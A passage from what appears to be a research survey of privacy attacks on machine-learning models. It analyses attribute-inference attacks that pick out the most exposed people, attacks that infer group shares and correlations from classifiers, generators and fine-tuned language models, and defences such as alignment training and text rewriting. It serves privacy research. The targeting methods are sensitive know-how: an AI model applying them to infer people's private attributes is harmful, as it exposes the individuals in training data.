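The likely reason is that the angle has a sign. Kabir and colleagues report values from −0.33 to 0.71 for the states, which would be about −19° to 41° if the unit is radians. Swapping the two labels, or the two values of the sensitive attribute, changes which line is steeper, which flips the sign. The correlations were negative in the census data, so the most exposed states had the largest angles, but positive in the Texas data, so the most exposed patients had the smallest.

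Kabir and colleagues argue that a reversed ranking can still be useful, and their instructions for repeating the experiment count a result close to either 1 or −1 as a success. This is a reasonable way to measure how much information the angle contains, but an attacker who sees only the angles doesn't know which end of the list to attack. If he follows the published steps on the Texas data, he will pick the people whose sensitive attribute he is least able to guess.

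The attacker can probably work out the direction of the correlation from the confidence scores. If high earners usually get higher scores when listed as married than when listed as single, the model links marriage with high income, and he can choose the sign of the angle accordingly. Ignoring the sign wouldn't work as well, because the states with the weakest correlations had angles near −0.33. Without the minus sign, they would rank above states with stronger correlations and angles near zero.

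Knowing the overall direction of the correlation is enough to identify the most exposed groups only if the direction is the same in every group. If married people earned more in some states and less in others, the most exposed states would be at both ends of the list, with the safest somewhere in the middle. Kabir and colleagues didn't test such a case, since their census correlations were all zero or negative and their Texas correlations were all zero or positive.

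### Attacking only the most exposed people

An attacker who can rank groups can guess marital status only for the people he is likely to be right about. In the simpler of two targeted attacks, he queries the model about a random sample of the records and computes an angle for every value of every non-sensitive attribute. He picks the attribute whose angles vary most, such as state, and adds its most exposed groups to his targets one by one until he has the share of people he wants. Then he runs CSMIA or LOMIA on them.

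Kabir and colleagues compared this with imputation, the standard statistical method for filling in missing values. The imputing attacker never queries the model. He trains a classifier on auxiliary data to infer the sensitive attribute from the label and the other attributes. These data have the same distribution as the model's training data in "ideal" imputation and a different one in "practical" imputation. He targets the groups he guesses best in the auxiliary data, so the methods in the next table don't all attack the same people.

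| People attacked | CSMIA | LOMIA | Ideal imputation | Practical imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, everyone | 62.6% | 61.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |
| Census, most exposed 5% | 73.3% | 73.8% | 66.9% | 64.3% |
| Texas, everyone | 61.0% | 61.5% | 59.3% | 51.6% |
| Texas, most exposed 10% | 62.8% | 69.7% | 66.8% | 49.0% |
| Adult, everyone | 70.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| Adult, most exposed 10% | 81.6% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 65.2% |

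The census result is close to what the label rule predicts. The most exposed 5% should be the two or three states with correlations near −0.5, where the rule would be right about 74.5% of the time. The attack uses the model to identify these states. The number of hidden layers made little difference. LOMIA's accuracy on the most exposed 5% was between 73% and 74% with two, three or four layers.

The Adult result is the most realistic, because Kabir and colleagues didn't adjust the correlations in those data. The attacker grouped people by occupation, and correlations within occupations ranged from −0.17 to −0.55. Even the strongest would give the label rule only 77.5% accuracy in a balanced group, so the 82% accuracy probably comes partly from occupations in which most people have the same marital status. The angle may help find those groups too, but if so, a strong correlation isn't the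 only thing that exposes a group.

Direction is again a problem in the targeted attacks, too. In the written steps, the attacker picks the groups with the smallest angles, but in the explanation that follows, the attacker picks those with the largest. Only picking the largest finds the exposed states in the census data, while only picking the smallest finds the exposed patients in the Texas data. Both attacks gained accuracy, so they must have used the right order each time, but Kabir and colleagues don't explain how an attacker would choose it.

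### A perfect score on few patients

The second targeted attack combines several attributes. The attacker takes the attributes whose angles vary most, finds the more exposed half of the people for each one, and attacks those who are in the more exposed half for all of them. On the Adult data, this raised accuracy for the most exposed 10% to 87%. On the census data, it did slightly worse than using the state alone.

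On the Texas data, both CSMIA and LOMIA reached 100% for the most exposed 1% of patients. Kabir and colleagues don't report how many patients that was. The number would be about 500 if the training set had 50,000 records, or about 100 if each of the ten groups contributed 1,000.

The attack was right only two thirds of the time for the most exposed 5%, and at that rate even 100 correct guesses in a row can't be luck. Something about these patients must make their sex easy to infer. One of the five attributes that define the group is the diagnosis on admission, and some diagnoses, such as complications of pregnancy, occur in only one sex. If that is the explanation, the attacker could have guessed correctly without the model. Ideal imputation reached only 78% at the same budget, but on its own selection of patients. Without the number of patients and their diagnoses, the 100% is weak evidence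 about what the model leaks.

### Does the attacker need the model?

If imputation works as well as querying the model, releasing the model gives the attacker nothing new. Jayaraman and Evans compared imputation with several attribute inference attacks, including their own version of CSMIA. Their imputing attacker had plenty of records from the same distribution as the training data.

| Method | Sex, Census | Race, Census | Sex, Texas | Ethnicity, Texas |
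|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| CSMIA | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |

CSMIA beat imputation only for sex in the census data. Its 6% for race shows a weakness. The attacker tries seven values and picks the one that makes the person's label most probable, ignoring that most people in the data are white. This weakness could not hurt the attack in the 2025 experiments on the census and Texas data, because exactly half the people in each training set had each value of the sensitive attribute.

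Jayaraman and Evans also varied how much data the attacker had. The attacker had to name the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of all patients were. With 5,000, 500 and 50 auxiliary records, imputation was right for 62, 39 and 24 of the 100 respectively, and the best black-box attack for 60, 42 and 33. A white-box attack, which looked for neurons that respond to Hispanic patients, was right for 64, 51 and 50. The model was therefore of little use when the attacker already had good data, but valuable when the attacker had almost none.

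Kabir and colleagues build on this second finding. They argue that outsiders seldom have data that match a private training set, so it is fairer to compare their attacks with practical imputation, which the attacks beat in most tests. In one experiment on the Adult data, they gave the imputing attacker between 100 and 5,000 records with the wrong proportion of single people. When only 10% or 20% of these records were of single people, compared with 52% in the training data, imputation did worse than CSMIA and LOMIA regardless of the number of records.

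In another experiment, the baseline attacker's data had the right overall correlation but the same correlation in every occupation. CSMIA and LOMIA beat this attacker in three of the five occupations with above-average correlations.

The general point is sound, but the comparison unfairly favours the attacks. Anyone can look up roughly how many adults are single, so an attacker would notice that 10% was wrong. More importantly, someone without the model can do better than practical imputation, which was right for 65% of people in the Adult data. The label rule would be right for 70%, and it requires only the income brackets, which the attacker already has, and the common knowledge that married people more often have high incomes. CSMIA and LOMIA do no better than the label rule on the data as a whole.

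Ideal imputation also falls short of the upper limit its name suggests. An attacker with data from the same distribution should do at least as well as the label rule, which would score about 74.5% in the most exposed 5% of the census data, but ideal imputation scored only 67%. This is plausibly because it had too little auxiliary data to show how the correlation differed among 51 states. When the targeted attacks beat ideal imputation on the census data, they may therefore be beating a poorly trained baseline. On the Adult data, where the correlations are real, the targeted attacks and ideal imputation performed equally well for the most exposed 10%.

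The ranking is the best evidence that the model helps the attacker. In the census experiment, the attacker used the model to find which states had the strongest correlations, and could not have learned this from any outside source.

The follow-up tried to rank individuals instead of groups. Its attacker invents 2,000 people who resemble the target and computes the angle for them. On the Adult data, CSMIA was right for 83% of people in the top quarter by angle, compared with 70% of everyone. The improvement was small on the census data, where the figures were 70% and 66%. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the invented people.

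### Ranking correlations and estimating them

Kabir and colleagues write that they know of no earlier way to estimate label correlations in training data or to compare them between groups. But Creţu and colleagues had already estimated such correlations, though imprecisely. They did so for a whole dataset and didn't compare groups within it, so the comparison between groups may well be new.

Kabir and colleagues say that the angle used in the new attack can also estimate correlations, and their guide to the experiments lists this among the paper's main claims. An appendix mentions a "correlation estimation attack", which the paper doesn't describe. All the tests concern ranking, and none converts an angle into a correlation and measures the error.

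For the 51 states, the relation between angle and correlation was roughly a straight line, so an attacker who knew the line could convert an angle into a correlation. If an angle of −0.33 corresponds to no correlation and 0.71 to a correlation of −0.50, then an angle of zero means a correlation of about −0.16. The attacker couldn't have guessed that, and the Texas data would need a different line, sloping the other way. He could find the line by training shadow models on data with known correlations, but that would require the auxiliary or synthetic data that this attack is meant to do without.

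The angle also differs slightly from the correlation in what it measures, which is how the model's output changes when only marital status changes. Mehnaz and colleagues removed the "relationship" attribute from the Adult data because it reveals a person's marital status. If a model received both attributes, it could rely on "relationship" and ignore marital status. The two lines would then almost coincide, even though the correlation between marital status and the label would still be 0.44.

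Less obvious substitutes, such as age or number of children, could have a similar effect and may be more informative in some groups than in others. The census experiment varied the correlation from state to state by design, so it can't show how accurate the ranking remains when groups also differ in these other ways.

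## Group shares in generative and fine-tuned language models

A generative model produces new records that resemble its training data, such as photos of faces or rows of a census table. An attacker can estimate a group's share without shadow models. He generates many records, labels each one by whether it belongs to the group, and calculates the fraction that do.

*PriSampler* (Hu and Pang, 2023) tested this attack on diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a record step by step. Sex is a column in a generated table, so the attacker can read it directly. The Adult census data were 67.1% male, and a model trained on them produced records that were 67.4% male. Across twelve groups in three datasets, the largest error was 1.7 percentage points. For celebrity photos, the attacker needed a classifier to recognise men. The average error was between 1 and 4 points, depending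 on the type of diffusion model, and the largest was 6.8. About 500 samples were enough, and models that produced more realistic images gave more accurate estimates.

An error that is small in percentage points can still be large relative to a small group's share. The three smallest racial groups in the Adult data made up 3.2%, 1.0% and 0.8% of the training records, but only 1.9%, 0.6% and 0.5% of the generated ones.

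### Reading a correlation from the same samples

An attacker who labels each generated record for two attributes, such as marital status and income, can count the combinations in a two-by-two table and calculate the correlation. Creţu and colleagues write in their preprint that generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, reflect the statistics of their training data by design, "making a correlation attack trivial". The procedure is trivial, but the result is accurate only if the generator reproduces how the two attributes occur together and the labeller recognises both.

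Some errors distort the share, and others distort the correlation. In Table B, half the people are married and the correlation between marriage and high income is 0.6.

| What goes wrong | Estimated share | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.60 |
| The generator produces too few married people, but gives them the right incomes | 40% | 0.59 |
| The generator picks marital status at random in 30% of records | 50% | 0.42 |
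| The labeller gets each attribute wrong 10% of the time, at random | 50% | 0.38 |

Random labelling errors leave the share unchanged only because half the people are married. In Table C, the same labeller would raise the share from 20% to 26% and lower the correlation from 0.30 to 0.18. A labeller can also create a correlation. Suppose marriage and income are unrelated, as in Table A, but marital status is unclear in a fifth of the records, and in those the labeller assumes that high earners are married and low earners single. The share stays at 50%, but the correlation rises from 0 to 0.2.

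The attacker can correct for random labelling errors by measuring the labeller's error rate on records whose true labels he knows. If the rate is e in both directions, a true share p appears as e + (1 − 2e)p, from which he can calculate p. The generator's errors are harder to correct because he has no training data to compare its output with.

The group shares in a generator's output can differ from those in its training data. One of the diffusion models that Hu and Pang trained on equal numbers of men and women produced 46.4% men. The sampling method also affects the result. Models trained on 20% and 30% men produced 15% and 25% with a fast sampling method, but 19% and 28% with a slower one. Chance could explain part of the difference, since the slower method's figures come from only 500 images.

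There is less evidence about correlations. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) measures how much an attribute's frequency shifts between the training images and the generated ones. It treats each attribute separately, so a generator could score perfectly and still get the correlations between attributes wrong. Hu and Pang provide indirect evidence for tables. They trained a classifier on generated Adult records and tested it on real ones, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80%. The generated records must therefore preserve much of the relationship between income and the other attributes, but Hu and Pang didn't calculate any correlations.

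### Counting patients in generated conversations

Organisations often fine-tune a general language model, which means training it further on their own data. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, introduced two attacks that infer group shares in the fine-tuning data. Using ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' messages and doctors' replies, they tried to infer what share of the patients were women or had a certain kind of illness.

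They fine-tuned models in two ways. In chat-completion mode, the model learns to predict every word of the conversation, including the patient's message. In question-answering mode, it learns to predict only the doctor's reply to the patient's message.

The simpler attack needs only black-box access. The attacker gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and lets it continue the text 2,000 times. Another language model, GPT-4o, labels the patient in each text as female, male or unclear, and the attacker discards the unclear ones. If n texts remain for an opening t, the estimated share is

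r̂(t) = (1/n) · Σ P(s)

where P(s) is 1 if the patient in text s is a woman and 0 if he is a man. The final estimate is the average over three openings.

Discarding the unclear texts can bias the estimate. If 60% of women but 40% of men mention something that reveals their sex, a balanced dataset will appear to be 60% female. The experiments avoid this problem because Huang and colleagues used only conversations in which the patient's sex was clear. GPT-4o also supplied the "true" labels for the training data, so some of its mistakes should cancel out. It probably made few mistakes, since human checkers agreed with all 100 of the sex labels they inspected and with 97% of 200 diagnosis labels.

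### Estimating the share from word frequencies

The second attack uses shadow models. The attacker fine-tunes five or six shadow models for each of seven shares of women, from 20% to 80%, and generates about 100,000 texts per opening from each model. The attacker then calculates the fraction of texts that contain each word, selects the words whose frequencies best track the share of women, and trains a meta-classifier to estimate the share from those frequencies, much as Suri and Evans did with the parameters of classifiers.

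This attacker has to know the original model, the fine-tuning method and the size of the dataset. The attacker also needs other conversations from the same source, which may differ from the training data only in the share of women.

Huang and colleagues tested both attacks on models fine-tuned on 6,500 conversations, of which 30%, 50% or 70% were with women. The table shows the average error in percentage points. In the last column, the attacker asks the model what share of the patients are women, a question Pythia didn't answer.

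| Model | Fine-tuning mode | Counting | Word frequencies | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Chat completion | 2.6 | 3.3 | 16.4 |
| Pythia | Chat completion | 3.8 | 4.4 | – |
| Llama 3 | Chat completion | 1.1 | 3.9 | 12.7 |
| Llama 1 | Question answering | 17.8 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Pythia | Question answering | 26.8 | 13.1 | – |
| Llama 3 | Question answering | 14.5 | 8.8 | 13.0 |

An attacker who always answered 50% would be off by 13.3 percentage points on average. Both attacks easily beat that in chat-completion mode. In question-answering mode, the counting attack did worse than the constant answer on all three models, and the word-frequency attack clearly beat it only on the two Llama models.

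Counting fails in question-answering mode because the model never learns to write patients' messages like those in the data. Before fine-tuning, 64% of the patients Llama 1 generated were women. After question-answering fine-tuning on data in which the true share was 30%, the attack still estimated about 66% because it was measuring the original model's tendency to generate women.

The word-frequency attack relies on weaker clues in question-answering mode. In chat-completion mode, the best words for Llama 1 included "her", "his" and "female". In question-answering mode, the best words for Llama 3 included "cigarette", "squats" and "nifedipine", a blood-pressure drug, all of which became more common as the share of men rose. The attacker also needs to know the original model. When the attacker trained Llama 3 shadow models to attack Llama 1, the error for shares of 30% and 70% rose from about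 7 percentage points to 20, the same as always guessing 50%.

The test may overstate the accuracy of the word-frequency attack, because the three true shares were among the seven that the attacker used for the shadow models. The error was exactly zero for the three Llama 1 models with a 50% share in chat-completion mode. The attack would probably do worse on a share of 45%, which none of the shadow models had.

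For illnesses, Huang and colleagues tested only the counting attack, on models fine-tuned on 50,000 conversations. Mental disorders were the main concern in 5.1% of them and digestive disorders in 12.7%. The attack's estimates were off by at most 1.9 percentage points in chat-completion mode and 3.9 in question-answering mode. Counting probably works better here than for sex because doctors' replies mention the illness too. But a small error is not always evidence of a leak, since Pythia's error for mental disorders was 1.8 points before fine-tuning and about the same afterwards.

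The attack largely missed conversations about childbirth and fertility, which made up 10.6% of the data. Its estimates were off by 4.6 to 8 percentage points, apparently because the original models almost never generated text on the subject. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made such text less likely. That is unlikely to explain the errors for Llama 1 and Pythia, which hadn't even been trained to follow instructions.

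### Correlations in language models

No published study appears to have inferred a correlation, rather than a share, from a language model. The obvious method would be to label each generated conversation with the patient's sex and illness, then calculate the correlation between the two. This should work best in chat-completion mode, where the model learns what kinds of patients write in and what they complain of.

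Question-answering mode might hide the share of women but still reveal something about a correlation. This kind of fine-tuning teaches the model how replies depend on messages, so an attacker could write pairs of patient messages that differ only in the patient's sex and compare how often the model's replies suggest a certain diagnosis. To turn the result into a correlation, the attacker would still need the share of women from another source, and the difference might come from the model's original training.

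### Steering an image generator

The owner of a generator can hide a group's share by changing what the generator produces. The simplest way is to remove surplus records until the groups are equal, but if only 10% of the generated faces are male, this discards 80% of the images. Hu and Pang's method, PriSampler, instead steers each image towards a chosen group.

They first generate images, score each finished image for how male it looks, and save a half-finished version of it from an earlier step. A linear classifier then finds the boundary between future men and future women among the half-finished images. To produce a new face, PriSampler stops at the same step and moves the half-finished image x in the direction h, perpendicular to the boundary:

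x′ = x + αh

A positive α leads to a man and a negative α to a woman. If the owner uses each equally often, the attacker should count 50% men whatever the training data contained.

On the celebrity photos, the group's share was on average within one percentage point of 50%. When Hu and Pang balanced sex and age together, the average error was 2.0 or 3.6 points, depending on the sampling method. They suggest that the two attributes are entangled, so changing one affects the other. The defence also reduced image quality. For one model, the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, rose from 26 to 40. In tabular data, the groups were exactly equal in size. The F1 score of a classifier trained on the generated records usually fell by less than 2 points, but it fell by 6 when the defence balanced age in a bank's customer data.

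The defence requires the owner to keep the model private, because anyone who has it can sample from it in the ordinary way. *QuanText* points out that the defence may also leave clues in other attributes. In a generated census table with equal numbers of men and women, an attacker might still learn the original shares by counting husbands and wives.

### Alignment training as a defence

Huang and colleagues tried a simpler defence for language models by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely next words. For Llama 3 models whose training data were 30%, 50% and 70% female, a low temperature changed the attacker's estimates to 20%, 45% and 87%, and a very high one changed them to 46%, 57% and 69%. The estimates stayed in the right order at both temperatures, so an attacker who knew the setting could correct for it.

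Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, instead use alignment training, which developers normally use to make a model's answers more helpful or less harmful. After fine-tuning, the owner uses it to move the share of women in the model's output towards a target, such as 50%, without needing the training data.

They adapted two standard methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. If the model generates too few women, the owner marks texts about women as preferred, and otherwise texts about men. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) repeatedly generates a batch of texts, 500 in the ChatDoctor experiments, and gives each text s a reward:

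- P(s) if the batch's share of women is too low,
- 1 − P(s) if it is too high,
- 0 if it is within 3 points of the target, at which point training stops.

The next table shows results for Llama 1 models fine-tuned on ChatDoctor in chat-completion mode, with true shares of 30%, 50% and 70%. Attack errors are in percentage points. Answer quality measures how similar the model's replies are to real doctors' replies.

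| Defence | Counting error | Word-frequency error | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
| Fine-tuning on a balanced subset | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| Changing the temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 0.802 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

Both alignment methods made counting useless, at least for an attacker who took the result at face value. They gave less protection against the word-frequency attack, which still did much better than always answering 50%. Fine-tuning on a balanced subset protected against both attacks, but the owner must still have the data and be willing to retrain the model.

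DPO may still reveal the group share, even though its counting error of 17.4 points suggests the best protection. The models' output was only 4.3 points away from 50% on average. The error can be as high as 17.4 points only if nearly all these deviations were on the opposite side of 50% from the true share, so that models trained mostly on men generated slightly more women than men, and vice versa. An attacker who knew about the defence could infer that the majority in the training data was the group generated less often. The attacker could also apply the same alignment training to the shadow models, a test that Huang and colleagues don't report.

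How well the defence works also depends on the attacker's wording, since the alignment training used the same openings as the attack. With four new openings, the counting error was 11.7 points for DPO and 7.6 for GRPO, compared with 4.2 for undefended models. The choice of target matters too, as an experiment with illnesses showed. The target for mental disorders was 5%, almost exactly the true share, and the defence made the attacker's estimate more accurate.

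The evidence that alignment training preserves a model's usefulness comes mainly from MedCalc-Bench, a dataset of medical calculations. Results on the other dataset, ChatDoctor, can't show whether a defence undoes the benefit of fine-tuning, because Llama 1 had an answer quality of 0.846 before it saw any of the conversations. On MedCalc-Bench, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a Qwen 2.5 model from 17% to 37%. Accuracy stayed at 37% after either alignment method, compared with 35% for a model trained on a balanced subset. But the defences had little leakage to prevent on this dataset. The attacker wanted to know what share of the problems involved a certain kidney-function formula, and the true share was 3%, 5% or 7%. In chat-completion mode without any defence, the counting attack's estimate was off by 1.0 percentage point, hardly better than the 1.3 points from always answering 5%.

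### Rewriting text before release

Some data holders want to publish the text itself. *QuanText* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a text collection to hide its group shares. In one experiment, the texts are tweets, and the secret is a share such as the proportion that support legal abortion.

1. The data holder lists the attributes that matter, here topic, stance and sentiment, and uses similar public data to model how they are related. The model is a tree in which each attribute depends on at most one other. For the tweets, stance and sentiment both depend on topic.
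2. For each part of the tree, the method constructs γ alternative distributions, finds the k closest to the real data, and picks one of these at random.
3. It draws a new combination of attributes for each tweet from the chosen distributions, and matches combinations to tweets so that as few attributes as possible change.
4. A language model rewrites each tweet to fit its new attributes, reusing phrases from the original.

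Under ideal conditions, the method limits how much the release improves an attacker's chance of guessing the exact share. The chance can increase by a factor of at most

(γ/k)^m · l

where m is 1 plus, for every attribute that depends on another, the number of values the other attribute can take. The factor l allows for writing style that gives away content, and is 1 if style reveals nothing. The guarantee assumes that the language model always rewrites the text correctly.

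For a single attribute, such as the sex of ChatDoctor patients, m is 1, so a ratio γ/k of 4 makes a correct guess at most four times as likely. The guarantee is much weaker for the tweets, where m is 11 because there are five topics and two attributes depend on topic. With 3,000 tweets, the share can take 3,001 values, so a blind guess is right at least once in 3,001 tries. A ratio of 2 allows a correct guess to become 2,048 times as likely, which permits a success rate of 68% or more. A ratio of 3 allows a factor of about 177,000, so the guarantee no longer rules out any success rate.

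The defence works better in practice than this suggests. When an attacker estimated the share of tweets about abortion by labelling and counting the released tweets, the error rose from about 1 point at a ratio of 12 to about 10 points at a ratio of 2, while a combined measure of the text's usefulness fell from 0.85 to 0.77. Two differentially private methods for generating text left the attacker's error low at every privacy setting tested.

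QuanText can also protect the share of tweets that combine two attributes, such as abortion as the topic and a favourable stance. This share is one cell of a two-way table, so the method comes closer to hiding a correlation than the other defences do. But it can also destroy correlations that honest users need. In the tree, stance and sentiment each depend only on topic, so the new combinations contain no link between them among tweets on the same topic, even if the original tweets had a strong one.

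## Whether the two kinds of attack can replace each other

Attacks on group shares and attacks on correlations differ in what the attacker needs and in what he can do with the answer.

| Attack | What the attacker infers | Access to the model | Auxiliary data | Must the attribute be a model input? | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganju and colleagues, Suri and Evans | Group share | Parameters | Yes | No | Learn the make-up of a company's data |
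| Suri and colleagues | Which of two group shares is right | Queries (labels are enough) | Yes, from the same source | No | Learn the make-up of a company's data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Group share in another party's data | Confidence scores | Yes, plus the attacker's own contribution | No | Profile a partner's customers |
| Chase and colleagues, Chaudhari and colleagues | Group share, or whether a group is present | Queries, after adding false training records | Yes | No, but the attacker must be able to pick out members | Profile a partner's customers |
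| Huang and colleagues, counting | Group share | Generated text | No, but a tool to label the text | No, but it must show in the text | Profile the people in the text |
| Creţu and colleagues | Correlation between two inputs | Confidence scores or labels | No, but the attributes' distributions and correlations with the outcome | Yes, both attributes | Guess individuals' attributes |
| Kabir and colleagues | Ranking of groups by label correlation | Confidence scores | No, but the label and other attributes of everyone studied | Yes | Choose whom to attack |

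Most group-share attacks and the correlation attack of Creţu and colleagues each assume roughly what the other infers. The auxiliary records used to infer a share already show how the attributes and the label go together. Creţu and colleagues object that someone with such records "could readily compute the correlations". Their own attacker has no records but knows how common each value of each attribute is.

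As published, neither attack can replace the other. It is less clear whether modest changes would let a group-share attack find a correlation, or a correlation attack find a group share.

### One definition for both

The game of Suri and Evans already covers both targets, since the attacker could choose Tables A and B as his two candidates. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) extended the game to any number of candidates. The trainer draws a value r at random from a set R and trains on the distribution with that value, and the attacker guesses r. His advantage is the average error of the best blind guess minus the average error of his attack. For a group share, R runs from 0 to 1, and always guessing 50% is off by 25 percentage points on average. For a correlation, R could run from −1 to 1, and always guessing 0 would be off by 0.5 on average.

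Like the definition, the method extends easily from shares to correlations. An attacker can train shadow models on datasets with different correlations instead of different shares. Creţu and colleagues did much the same for pairs of inputs, and in their white-box tests they reused the meta-classifier designs of Ganju and colleagues.

### From a joint share to a correlation

An attacker who can infer shares may not need new shadow models to infer correlations. He can treat "married with a high income" as a group, infer its share p11, and compute the label correlation from p11, the share p of married people, and the share q of high earners. Chase and colleagues exclude groups that depend on the label by defining the property on a record's features alone, and Suri and Evans also write their group shares as functions of the features. But the game itself allows a property that includes the label.

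If half the people are married and half have high incomes, the formula becomes

label correlation = (p11 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 4 · p11 − 1

An error in p11 therefore produces an error four times as large in the correlation. In general the multiplier is 1 / √( p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) ), which is at least four. The multiplier is 5 for Table C, and about 15 if 5% of people are married and 10% have high incomes.

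Suri and Evans reported a typical error of 0.23 when inferring the share of women in the Census data. Four times that is 0.92, which makes the answer useless, since always answering 0 would typically be off by only 0.58 if every correlation were equally likely. For the share of girls in the bone-age data, the typical error of 0.032 becomes about 0.13. That would be enough to tell a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.6 most of the time, and it is about half the typical error of 0.27 that Creţu and colleagues got from 100 queries.

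This is only an illustration, because nobody measured those errors for p11. A group defined partly by the label might leak more than an ordinary group, since the label is what the model learns to predict. The range also differs, as p11 can't exceed 50% in this example.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows p and q exactly. If he gets p11 right for Table B but believes that 60% of people are married instead of 50%, he will calculate a correlation of 0.41 instead of 0.6. He could reduce the multiplier by inferring the share of high earners who are married. When p and q are both 50%, the correlation is twice that share minus one, so an error in the share only doubles. But he would need shadow models that differ in this share and in nothing else that matters.

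Even if this method were as accurate as it was on the bone-age data, it could not replace the ranking attack. In Kabir and colleagues' experiment, each of 51 states supplied about 2% of the training data, so the married high earners of any one state made up at most about 1%. A typical error of 3 percentage points would be larger than the quantity the attacker wants to measure. The angular difference, their measure based on confidence scores, avoids this problem because the attacker queries the model about each state's residents separately.

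The ranking attack can't replace a group-share attack either. If an accurate model takes marital status as an input, the gap between its predictions for "married" and "single" shows how marriage is linked to income, but not how many people are married.

### What an ideal model reveals

Hartmann and colleagues give the best argument for keeping the two kinds of attack separate. They ask what a model would reveal if it learned the exact probability of each label for every combination of inputs.

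If marital status is an input, a change in the share of married people alone does not change the ideal model's answers, as Chase and colleagues also reasoned. In Table A, 50% of married people have high incomes, and in Table B, 80% do. An ideal model has to reflect this change in the label correlation, unless another input, such as age, accounts for the whole difference.

Hartmann and colleagues use linear regression to show how an imperfect model can leak a share. Suppose the true relation is y = x + 1, but the model can only fit a line through the origin. If the training inputs are all close to 1, the best slope is about 2. If they are all close to 4, it is about 1.25. The relation between x and y is the same in both cases, but the slope reveals which inputs were common. A small training set can have a similar effect even if the model can represent the true relation, because the size of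 the model's random errors depends on the training inputs.

Their experiments on artificial data support the distinction. They attacked small neural networks with the white-box method of Ganju and colleagues and the black-box method of Zhang and colleagues. When two candidate distributions differed in how the inputs determined the label, the networks that fitted their data best were the easiest to attack. When the distributions differed in how common different inputs were, better-fitting networks generally leaked less, and so did networks trained on more records. But this held mainly when the attacker had to estimate a value on a continuous scale. When the attacker only had to choose between two extremes, the attacks were often almost perfect however well the network fitted.

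Better training should therefore make a model leak less about a group's share and more about a label correlation, but this difference depends on the attribute being an input. When it isn't, even an ideal model's answers can change with the group's share. Hartmann and colleagues checked earlier experiments for this condition. The Census classifiers take sex as an input, so an ideal one would hide the share of women, but the photo classifiers don't take age as an input, so even an ideal one might reveal the share of older people.

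In such cases a correlation can reveal a share. Hartmann and colleagues imagine a sports shop whose model predicts purchases from features including the time of year. A competitor who wants to know where the shop's customers live can check whether the model predicts more surfboard purchases in June or in December. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of customers in the northern hemisphere who are shown a surfboard in June buy it and 10% do in December, and that the figures are reversed in the south. If the model, which has no location data, predicts 25% for June and 15% for December, then 75% of the customers are northern. The competitor can infer this share from the correlation between month and purchase only because he knows the seasonal pattern in each hemisphere.

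### Experiments that change both at once

An experiment that varies group shares can easily change the label correlation too. The first row of the next table uses rounded rates of high income from the Adult data, 10% for women and 30% for men, and assumes equal numbers of women and men. The other rows show two ways to reduce the share of women to 10%.

| Training set | Share of women | Women with high incomes | Men with high incomes | Everyone with high incomes | Size of label correlation |
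|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Fewer women, same rate for each sex | 10% | 10% | 30% | 28% | 0.13 |
| Fewer women, same overall rate | 10% | 2% | 22% | 20% | 0.15 |

A meta-classifier that can tell models trained on the first set from models trained on the second may have detected the share of women, the share of high earners or the correlation between the two traits. An experimenter can't always isolate one of these differences, because the two shares limit how strong the correlation can be. With 10% women and 20% high earners, the correlation can reach a size of 0.25 only if women are more likely than men to be high earners. If no woman had a high income, its size would be only 0.17.

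Ganju and colleagues let the share of high earners vary with the share of women. Suri and Evans kept the share of high earners constant, which was one of the changes that reduced the attack's accuracy from 97% to 62%. But if women and men have different rates of high income, keeping the overall rate constant while the share of women changes means changing the rate for at least one sex. An ideal model would learn the new rates, so keeping the overall rate constant can add a clue to the share of women as well as remove one.

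In that experiment, where the two shares were 38% and 65% women, the correlation itself probably wasn't the main clue. If each sex kept its original rate, the correlation would be 0.22 in one set and 0.24 in the other. If the experimenter kept the overall rate at 23% and the gap between the sexes at 19 points, the correlation would be about 0.22 in both sets, but the rates for women and men would each be about 5 points higher in the set with more women. That increase could explain part of the 62% accuracy. Correlation becomes a more serious confounder when one of the shares is extreme.

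This also complicates the finding by Suri and colleagues that leakage shows no clear trend with the correlation between the group and the task. They used one correlation for each pair of group and task, but averaged the attack's accuracy over training sets in which the group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The correlation generally varies with the share, and at 0% and 100% it is undefined because everyone has the same value of the attribute. Their finding therefore shows that the correlation in the source data is a poor guide to how much a model leaks about the group's share, but not that the correlation in a particular training set has no effect.

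The experiments on correlations are better controlled. Kabir and colleagues held the group share fixed in their Census and Texas tests, and Creţu and colleagues held each variable's distribution fixed in their synthetic tests. However, Kabir and colleagues controlled neither the share nor the correlation in their tests on the Adult data.

### Whether these facts need protecting

Researchers disagree about whether group shares and correlations are worth hiding. Creţu and colleagues don't regard the label correlation as a secret and worry more about facts that the model doesn't need to disclose. One of their examples is a model used to prioritise admissions to an alcohol rehabilitation clinic. Statistics on how attributes combine in its training data could reveal a detailed profile of the people who register there.

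Kabir and colleagues worry that an attacker can use the label correlation to choose victims, which is possible even if the overall correlation is public. Everyone may know that married people earn more on average, but few know in which states or occupations the link is strong enough to make guessing worthwhile. There is therefore more reason to keep the differences between groups secret than the correlation for the whole dataset.

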